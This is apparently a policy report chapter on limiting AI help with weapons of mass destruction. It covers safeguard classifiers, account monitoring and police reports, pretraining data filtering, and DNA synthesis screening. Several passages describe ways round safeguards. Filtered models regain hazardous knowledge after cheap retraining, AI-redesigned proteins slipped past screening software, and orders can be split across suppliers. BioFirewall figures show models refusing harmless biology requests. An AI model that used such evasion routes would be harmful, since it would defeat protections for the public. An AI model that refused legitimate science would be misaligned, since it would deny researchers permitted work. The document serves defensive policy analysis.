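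One remedy is to lower the threshold for biological models, which the United States briefly did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the requirement. A lower threshold covers more models but still selects them by size, so it would include a large model of plant proteins and miss a small one built for a dangerous purpose.

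Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, as *The Case for ESM3* proposes. But the Act's heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models, and a model that produces only proteins does not clearly qualify, because the criterion in the Commission's guidelines is the ability to generate language, images or video.

Capability tests would be a better trigger than either. A developer could test whether its model can predict or design traits that would make a pathogen more harmful, and restrict the model only if it can. Chan and colleagues favour this approach, with responsibilities that increase with a tool's capabilities and apply to everyone involved, from data suppliers to DNA manufacturers. They also warn against treating every generative model as equally dangerous.

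In the survey of biological tools that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5 per cent of the 57 leading tools had at least one open-source component. The survey found no link between how open a tool was and how useful it might be for misuse, so developers were apparently not holding back the riskier tools. The field was also growing fast, with almost as many tools appearing in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The full list spans 76 countries, so a licensing rule in any one country would not cover most developers.

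Tiered access would replace the choice between publishing a tool and keeping it private. Most biological models would stay open to all. A middle group might be offered to registered scientists as a hosted service, and the few most hazardous models might be available only to approved laboratories under supervision. Reviewers of a scientific paper could still check its claims through the hosted service, but they could not examine the model's inner workings or adapt it freely. Academic groups would also need funding to run the service for years after a grant ended. Without it, many would publish the weights or drop the project.

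Some biosecurity researchers would also apply the tiers to training data, much as biosafety levels determine how a laboratory handles different microbes. A model cannot easily learn what its data do not contain, so the developers of Evo 2, the DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans.

The result shows both the appeal and the limits of the method. After further training on viruses of that kind in a later study, the published model regained a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering data is not enough by itself. Because the weights and the viral genomes were both public, anyone with the necessary skill could train the model on those genomes. Filtering would have been more effective if access to either had been restricted.

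Genomes published years ago can't be recalled, and neither can released model weights, but access to new data could still be controlled, especially laboratory measurements of how particular changes affect a virus's behavior. These measurements are expensive to make, so comparatively few institutions hold them before publication, and a funder or journal could require them to go into a controlled archive. Aum's biologists could not have produced data of this quality, and neither could most groups today.

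Restrictions would burden useful work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up vaccines and treatments. Data that help to design a vaccine against a future variant can also show which variants are dangerous. Slow approval could lead to deaths in an outbreak, when scientists need to share results within days. An archive would need a fast route for emergencies, and rules narrow enough that most virologists never have to apply.

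Controls on new data have practical advantages over licences for models. They apply to a limited number of laboratories, funders and journals that already review hazardous research, and they do not require anyone to predict what a finished model will be able to do. Like every measure here, they would work poorly if only a few countries adopted them, because anyone could get the data from a single open archive elsewhere.

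## Safeguards and monitoring while AI is in use

Licences and data archives serve as controls before anyone queries a model. Once a hosted model is in service, its provider must judge each request within seconds and each customer over weeks or months.

### From a question to a police report

If someone asks a chat assistant how to make a virus more dangerous, the first safeguard is the model's training to refuse such requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions or planning help that could enable violence, while still discussing violence for historical, factual or preventive reasons. Developers test for both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 handled 99.78 per cent of prohibited test requests correctly and refused 0.23 per cent of harmless ones. Its earlier Sonnet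 4.5 refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. These figures depend heavily on how difficult the test requests were.

A separate and usually smaller AI system, called a classifier, checks the question and the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's design, which reads each answer together with the question while the model is still writing. To save money, a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate but more expensive classifier. A false alarm by the first classifier therefore uses only some extra computing time.

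The final version of the classifier flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the previous system. The 0.05 per cent is not quite an error rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been dangerous, and it does not measure how many dangerous exchanges the classifier missed. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the classifier, and none found a single approach that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. Any safeguard can still fail, so a provider needs several.

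A classifier can also redirect a request without refusing it. When the classifier on Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks a biology question, a less capable model answers it. The company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a narrower classifier, introduced that August, cut the number of redirected questions by about 85 per cent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

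OpenAI says that a message may look harmless by itself but form part of a worrying pattern within or across conversations. Its automated systems look for such patterns, and trained staff read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the flag, close the account along with any others the person holds, or refer the case for deeper investigation. Users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

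The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 tested this process. The attacker killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI's systems had detected her account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and closed it, but they saw no credible and imminent planning and did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer, more flexible criteria. She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. According to The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*, whistleblowers told the Wall Street Journal that senior managers had overruled recommendations to call the police.

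The software found the account eight months before the attack, so the failure came later, when people had to decide what the conversations meant. A flag may also lead to no action. *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* (Lior, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the father of a Florida man who killed himself. The suit claims that Google had flagged the man's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

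AI companies now report some users to law enforcement. In October 2026 a Florida woman faced a felony charge after Anthropic's reviewers reported her conversation with Claude. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) says she had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun.

An imminent threat is much easier to recognise than a weapons programme. For most of Aum Shinrikyo's five years of weapons work, its members' technical questions would not have indicated a date or target. OpenAI no longer expects a user to spell out the target, means and timing, but it still looks for an imminent risk. For weapons of mass destruction, a provider needs a rule that also covers slow weapons development.

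### Finding a few plotters among a billion users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of them are planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else. It would then wrongly flag about 120,000 people.

| False-alarm rate | Plotters flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
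|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 120,000 | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.0001% | 90 | 1,200 | About 7% |

At the higher rate, about one flag in 1,300 identifies a real plotter. Catching all 100 plotters would hardly change that, because plotters are such a small share of users (the base rate) that even a tiny percentage of innocent users far outnumbers them. Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold helps much more, but 93 flags in 100 would still be wrong.

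A second check can achieve a similar improvement. Suppose it looks at an account's behaviour over several weeks, keeps 90 per cent of the plotters it receives and wrongly keeps 1 per cent of the innocent users. That leaves 81 plotters and 1,200 innocent people. If human reviewers then do equally well, about 73 plotters and 12 innocent people remain, so most of the remaining flags are correct. However, 27 of the 100 plotters have now escaped, compared with 10 after the first check.

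This works only if the checks make different mistakes. A vaccine researcher whose questions trigger a classifier will probably ask similar questions for weeks, so the second check is likely to flag them too. If the second check also flagged 20 per cent of the innocent users flagged by the first, 24,000 of them would remain alongside the 81 plotters. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as a previous ban, a false employer or a suspicious order at a DNA company. A provider can see the ban but will rarely know about the order.

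Human reviewers can supply context that software misses, for instance that the user is writing a novel or works in a hospital laboratory, but they are expensive. If 120,000 flags arrived every week and each took ten minutes to review, a company would need about 500 full-time reviewers. Lior points out that even trained mental health professionals find violence hard to predict, and that the moderators who read flagged conversations are not clinicians. Moderators would also need some knowledge of biology or chemistry to judge a possible weapons project.

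How many false flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues report, a person who exchanged 50 messages in a week would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, if flags fell at random. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 30 million people. The number would be smaller if, as is probable, flags cluster among people who often ask about sensitive subjects. That error rate is tolerable if an innocent user only loses an answer, but it would make the filter useless for deciding when to call the police.

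### What banks must report, and what AI companies must

Banks also search for a few criminals among millions of customers, and governments require them to report suspicious transactions. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank generally has 30 days to file the report and may not tell the customer about it. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report.

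The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that can compare them with reports from other banks. A payment that means little to one bank may matter alongside payments reported by others. Most countries have such a unit because international standards call for one, and the units exchange information through a network called the Egmont Group. The system's main fault is that a bank risks punishment for missing a criminal but seldom for reporting an innocent customer, so American banks file millions of reports a year, many of little use.

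AI companies have no comparable duty to report suspicious users. The incident reports that California and the European Union require cover model failures and serious harm, so a company can comply without naming a customer. American law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but that duty usually concerns an image or video that a reviewer can recognise. A reviewer reading a conversation about growing a virus may not be able to tell whether the user is a terrorist or a student.

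Lior asks whether American courts could create a wider duty by extending the *Tarasoff* case. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most states now accept some version of the rule. AI companies often see similar warning signs and have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists. But a plot to release a chemical in a crowd has no identifiable victim, so the rule would fit weapons of mass destruction badly even if courts applied it to chatbots. British Columbia's lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge, filed in California in September 2026, may give some guidance. According to NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI should have alerted the police.

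In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to tell the authorities when they become aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether this duty covers stand-alone chatbots. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) argues that chatbots fall between that law, which regulates platforms, and the AI Act, which mainly regulates models, and that the Digital Services Act should be applied to chatbots.

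Canada introduced a bill in June 2026 that would create a digital regulator and require chatbots to reduce the risk of users finding harmful content. According to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*, officials thought the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up. Parliament was still considering the bill in October.

For now, each company mostly sets its own threshold for reporting users. In the commentary *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Markus Brinsa complains that Anthropic reported two users within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either decision. Governments can also request user data. OpenAI's policy on such requests (2025) says the company discloses data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Investigators must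 already have a suspect to use the legal process.

Sending a report abroad is even harder. The user may live in one country, plan an attack in another and use a model from a third. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers asked OpenAI to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, and it agreed. But a terrorist could be in any of nearly 200 countries, and the police in some of them might treat a dissident's conversation as terrorism. There is also no body that brings AI companies' reports together, the way financial intelligence units do for banks, so a person banned by one company can start again with another.

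A narrow reporting duty would avoid the worst of the problems banks have had. Companies could be required to report only strong signs that a user was working on a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The reports would go to a national office with scientists on its staff, which could combine reports from several companies, discard the mistaken ones and decide which foreign authorities to trust with the rest. The law would need to penalize careless reporting as well as failure to report, or the office would soon receive more reports than it could read.

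### Privacy, research and uneven refusals

OpenAI met an angry public reaction in 2025 when it disclosed that it scanned conversations and might refer threats to the police, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, raises a similar objection on legal grounds. An earlier Canadian bill exempted private messages and, with one narrow exception for child abuse material, did not require companies to search for harmful content. Those protections followed criticism of a previous plan for monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Geist thinks a chatbot conversation is much more like a private message than a public post, since nobody else sees it.

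The current bill raises the same issue. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. A law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. A filter that blocks an answer without showing the conversation to anyone is therefore easier to justify than a rule that sends conversations to the state. People who fear a police visit may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a system that could have directed them to help.

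Safeguards also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better filters will not entirely solve this, because the same work can serve both medical and harmful purposes. Scientists developing the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom. Verified-user programmes give some researchers access, but students and independent researchers may not qualify.

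Refusals also vary between models for no reason a user can see. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Anthropic models responded to biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxin sequences as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless ones. Much of the burden on honest users therefore seems avoidable, and a company should have to show that it has tried to avoid it. Refusal is a crude test, since the model may not have recognised the sequence.

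The benefit of refusals is hard to measure because nobody knows how many attempts they have stopped. For weapons that could kill thousands, it still seems worth making some biologists wait for an answer or prove who they are. The case for reporting people is weaker because so few users are planning attacks that most suspects will be innocent unless someone checks each case carefully.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

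Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard stays with an open-weight model after it is downloaded, unlike classifiers, which are not part of the weights, and trained refusals, which other people have already removed from many open models.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of this idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats in the training data. They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents. In the strict version they removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a milder version they used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones late in training. The filtered models did much worse on the hazardous subjects but as well as the unfiltered models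 on unrelated tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of this training, with 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after their initial training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not a lot. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard with less than $100 of computing time. Getting the data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used harmless stand-in data and test questions that had cost their creators over $200,000, and a dangerous collection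 would require scarcer expertise.

That obstacle is lower for biological models because many protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of different sizes without viral proteins. The gap between these models and unfiltered ones on viral tasks widened as the models grew, although most of it came from one family of viruses and some families showed almost no change. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model. Black and colleagues (2025) had earlier retrained the DNA model Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes, but they had no unfiltered version for comparison and so could not measure how much of the lost ability returned.

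More precise methods may hold up better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing single words and fragments. Removing fragments left their largest model only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for removing whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also worked with medical text and actively suppressed the knowledge during training. Restoring it took over 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone.

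All of these were small models. Hadley's example of an open-weight model too large for a home computer has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the unsettled question of whether capable models could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material that passed a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering very large collections is expensive and prone to error, and can lower data quality.

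A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. A novice would learn little from it, but it could help a trained scientist who already has the right papers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted services could use this ability by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library for trusted customers only.

### Models on rented computers

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately often has to rent the machines, and the rental company can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It does not normally look at what customers do on the machines, and some services encrypt the work so that it cannot. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

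Such reports might reveal a state or company building a powerful model, but hardly ever a terrorist, whose computing jobs would be far too small to stand out. Restoring the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' study took 12 to 20 hours on a single advanced chip, less computing than many students use for a class project. Flagging every customer who ran a job that size would recreate the base-rate problem, with even less information about each person.

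Identity checks would be more useful once the police had another reason to suspect someone. With a court order, investigators could learn whether the suspect had rented computers, and perhaps recover files stored on them. The checks would also make it harder for a customer banned by one company to sign up with another under a new name, if the companies could lawfully share that information.

Cloud companies that run open-weight models and sell access to them could do more. They receive every question and answer, so they could use the same filters and review as the original developer would on its own service. A government could require these safeguards of any company that offers a highly capable model to the public. The safeguards would matter most for the largest open models, which few people can run at home.

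Companies can monitor how people use the AI models they host, but that advantage lasts only until a model small enough to run on a home computer is as capable. The first outsider able to notice that model's user may then be someone selling equipment, chemicals or DNA.

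## Checks on materials, equipment and synthetic DNA

A company that sells DNA can refuse an order without knowing whether the customer consulted an AI model. A supplier's refusal has the same effect whether the customer has a hosted model, an altered open-weight model or textbooks. If AI spreads know-how, the materials and equipment that plotters still lack will matter more.

In the invented example used earlier for the steps of an attack, better planning raised the chance of completing the planning step from 0.5 to 0.9. To bring the overall chance of success back to its original level, these controls would have to tighten enough to cut the chance of obtaining materials from 0.3 to about 0.17. If they stayed as good as they are now, the risk would be higher than before.

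The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI accept this reasoning for synthetic DNA. In June 2026 they signed an open letter asking Congress to require checks on DNA orders, as one of the letter's organisers reports in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, though their industry would bear much of the cost, whereas AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry pays for.

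### From the order to the delivery

DNA synthesis is the manufacture of DNA from a sequence that the customer sends as text. Chan and colleagues call it the natural place for a safeguard, because it turns a design on a computer into a molecule that can multiply in a living system. Synthesis screening usually goes like this:

1. The customer submits a sequence with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
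2. Software compares the sequence with databases of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. The supplier checks that the customer and the institution are genuine, and looks harder if the software has found a match.
4. A specialist examines the match and may ask the customer what the DNA is for.
5. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

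Vaccine developers have good reasons to order parts of harmful viruses, so a match does not mean that the customer is dangerous. The software can only flag orders for the supplier to review. The supplier can then learn more about the customer than an AI company can from an anonymous conversation, because it has a delivery address and can hold the order until it gets answers to its questions.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explains in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that the cost of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening orders hardly changes. Software does most of the screening, but a highly paid employee has to review each near-match to a dangerous sequence. As DNA gets cheaper, screening makes up a larger share of its price, so a company saves proportionally more by skipping it.

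Leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and adopted a common screening protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Membership is voluntary. Gammack, who heads a company that screens its orders, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor that does not screen may win the business, and that one careless supplier can undo everyone else's work.

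### American policy at the end of 2026

The US government's first guidance on screening, issued in 2010, was voluntary. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* as a result of President Biden's executive order on AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework.

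On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the nucleic acid screening framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about what would come next. The agencies missed their deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, a stricter part of the old framework was due to take effect on 13 October 2026. It would have required suppliers to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences resembled nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) pointed out that the promised guidance on how to do this had still not appeared.

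The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its terms. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also use software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA.

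Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test suppliers and their software by trying to fool them. The software will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years afterwards, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

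The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. A new machine will have to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. Machines already in laboratories remain a gap. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays Gronvall's concern, first reported by the journal *Science*, that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds much work on screening, writes in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that as far as it can tell, nobody works full time on securing these machines.

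For terrorism, the policy's most important limit is that it applies only to people who take federal money, and a terrorist group is unlikely to have a research grant. The policy would hinder such a group mainly if suppliers found it simpler to screen every order than to run two systems, as Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hopes they will. NTI replies that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to take on the cost. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress has not yet guaranteed.

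Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close the gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing new biosecurity tools. The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills into one that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, and to pass it early in the Congress that meets in January 2027. California's legislature has considered a similar state bill, AB 1864. Gammack welcomes the effort but fears a patchwork of state laws that customers could easily avoid.

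### Suppliers in other countries

Synthetic DNA is easy to post from abroad, and a national screening rule can affect foreign suppliers only through their customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal American rule would do this, because a foreign company that refused to screen would lose the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, likewise thinks that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. This would give exporters to the United States a reason to screen, but not companies that sell only to customers nearer home.

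In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening duties on sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. British government guidance published in October 2024 asks suppliers to check sequences and customers, but compliance is voluntary. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases so that officials can trace them, and bars individuals from buying or holding the listed items. The law does not itself set a procedure for screening DNA orders.

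### Chemicals, radioactive sources and nuclear material

Controls on chemicals also begin with lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Governments must declare the main activities that involve them and accept inspections, and the convention restricts trade with the few states that have not joined.

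Inspections were designed for large, fixed plants run by the company that sells the product. Compact plants make inspectors' work harder. Martinez, Perera and De Silva (2024) write in *Overview of Emerging Technologies with an Impact on Chemical Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* that it is also harder because chemical companies now hire other firms to manufacture for them. They think the convention's ability to recognise such changes has hardly grown. They recommend stronger checks on who receives exports, including 3D printers, and more studies of where supply chains are vulnerable.

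Retail sales need a different kind of check. The European Union's rules on ingredients for explosives offer a model, although they do not cover chemical weapons as such. They keep the most dangerous products from the general public and require sellers to report a suspicious purchase, theft or loss within 24 hours. A shop assistant can notice odd behaviour that a check against a list would miss. In the United States, by contrast, the main programme for securing chemical plants against terrorists expired in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it. The programme also checked the names of people with access to the plants against a terrorist watch list.

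Radioactive sources are easier to count than chemicals because each is a distinct object with an owner. In a 2003 code of conduct that is not legally binding, the International Atomic Energy Agency asks governments to license and register the more dangerous sources, protect them and control their export. The code's success depends on whether sellers check buyers' licences. The US Congress's auditors tested this undercover and reported in 2022 that two American companies had sold them radioactive material they had no right to buy. They recommended that sellers confirm each licence with the authority that issued it. In some cases, hospitals can remove the danger altogether by replacing a device that contains a source with an X-ray machine.

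Nuclear material is under the strictest controls. A 1980 convention requires its parties to protect nuclear material during international transport, and an amendment in force since 2016 extends this duty to nuclear plants and to civilian material in domestic use and storage. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also check the nuclear material records of states that have accepted safeguards. But most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military stocks, to which neither the convention nor the inspections apply in the same way.

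### Laboratories that work for others, and carriers

A plotter may try to hire a contract research organisation or an automated laboratory instead of buying materials. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in 2026 and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein. Ingredient costs fell from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

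When an AI model sends the instructions, the laboratory has to find out who controls the account, what the work is for and who will receive the product. The November policy controls where a federally funded laboratory buys its DNA but does not cover whom the laboratory works for. Monrad and colleagues announced a programme on such laboratory services and on physical materials, including live pathogens, but it is only beginning.

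Carriers transport what laboratories and manufacturers send. In March 2026 the logistics company DHL Group, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, explained its controls to the UN officials and experts who support resolution 1540. According to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), DHL requires its divisions to screen shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, US and EU sanctions lists. It applies central policies on export controls and customs, audits itself, and discusses possible violations with regulators where national law and data protection rules allow.

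This example is useful because a carrier can apply one standard even in countries whose export laws are weak or missing. But the account comes from the company itself and gives no figures on how many dangerous shipments it stopped or missed. Checking customers against sanctions lists catches only people whom governments have already identified, so Aum Shinrikyo would have passed such a check before its attack on the Tokyo subway. Carriers also usually rely on the sender's description of the contents.

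Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it. An unlabelled tube of engineered DNA can look like any other sample. The article concludes that past seizures owed more to luck than to design, and adds that the US Defense Department unknowingly shipped live anthrax to laboratories for years. Checks before dispatch therefore matter more than checks at the border, at least in biology.

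### How much weight physical controls can bear

Physical controls depend on a plotter needing something that a supplier can recognise and withhold. This is true of fissile material and often of a strong radioactive source, but much less so of chemicals and laboratory equipment with everyday uses. A seller can still notice an unusual combination of goods or a customer with no plausible business, but will also suspect many innocent people. Physical controls are therefore weakest in chemistry, where Aum succeeded.

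Screening orders for synthetic DNA can reduce the risk of a biological attack, but it doesn't block every route to one. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, and screening doesn't stop someone from taking a pathogen from nature or a laboratory freezer. However, a plotter who avoids synthesis loses some of its convenience and needs more of the hands-on skill that novices lack.

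Screening databases also lag behind advances in protein design. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could pass the screening software that suppliers use, Hindustan Times reports. The researchers ran their tests entirely on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. They warned the screening companies, which released fixes before the study was published. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the sequences that the researchers thought most likely to work.

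That episode supports both sides. The repair came quickly because the people who found the flaw told the companies first, which an attacker would not have done. Monrad and colleagues think many current screening methods may already need further repairs because of what AI agents can do. They support work on screening software that is harder to evade with AI, but are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less reliable. Someone also has to pay for regular updates and make sure suppliers install them. 王 reports that Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts whether NIST will get enough money for the work.

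Esvelt also points out that a customer could divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. The signatories of the open letter reply that compulsory records would let investigators connect orders that look harmless individually, and that people who know they can be traced are less likely to try. Records help most after an attack or once the police have a suspect. To stop an order in time, someone would have to compare different suppliers' records as they arrive, which raises problems of commercial secrecy. The November policy partly addresses this by sending flagged orders to federal authorities, but this leaves out any order that no software flags.

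Few published tests measure how well these checks work. In the best-known one, which the FBI approved and MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that should have worried them. The test measured only whether suppliers would ship the DNA, not whether the recipient could have used it, and it took place before the latest software and the new policy. The result is still poor for a system that relied on suppliers to be careful voluntarily, and it strengthens the case for NIST to run such tests regularly.

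By 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. That would strongly deter someone who chose a supplier at random, but it would not stop someone who knew which ones to avoid. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies that leave plotters unsure which suppliers would catch them. This is hard to reconcile with certification, since honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified.

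Coverage is probably weakest where governments have few inspectors and little money. In March 2026 Uganda hosted a course for African officials on preventing illicit transfers of chemicals in areas of conflict, one of many such efforts. Training cannot replace a licensing office, but some tools can be shared widely. One of Monrad's co-authors built free screening software that suppliers anywhere can use, and the Hindustan Times article proposes that India provide and maintain screening as an affordable service for laboratories across the Global South. A small supplier could then check sequences as well as a large supplier can, though it would still need someone to call when a customer's answers were inconsistent.

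## Whether resolution 1540 covers AI and what its 2027 review could change

Governments carry out resolution 1540 when they account for nuclear material or license chemical exports. Their duties towards AI are harder to establish because the resolution mentions neither AI nor software. Those duties also differ between paragraph 2, which covers people's actions, and paragraph 3, which covers the items they need.

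### What paragraphs 2 and 3 cover

Paragraph 2, on criminal law, covers attempts to obtain a weapon whatever tools a person uses, so someone who works on a nerve agent with a chatbot's advice should face the same charge as someone who works from a textbook. But in many legal systems an attempt requires more than preparation, and a person who has only asked a model questions may not have attempted anything yet. Some countries, such as Britain, also punish people for earlier steps, including preparing terrorist acts and collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

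States must also punish anyone who assists an attempt, and a company that runs an AI model can count as a non-state actor. Paragraph 2 does not specify what the helper must know. National criminal laws usually require knowledge or intent, so a provider whose filters failed would rarely be guilty. A provider whose staff had read a user's plans for a weapon and kept the account open would be more likely to be guilty.

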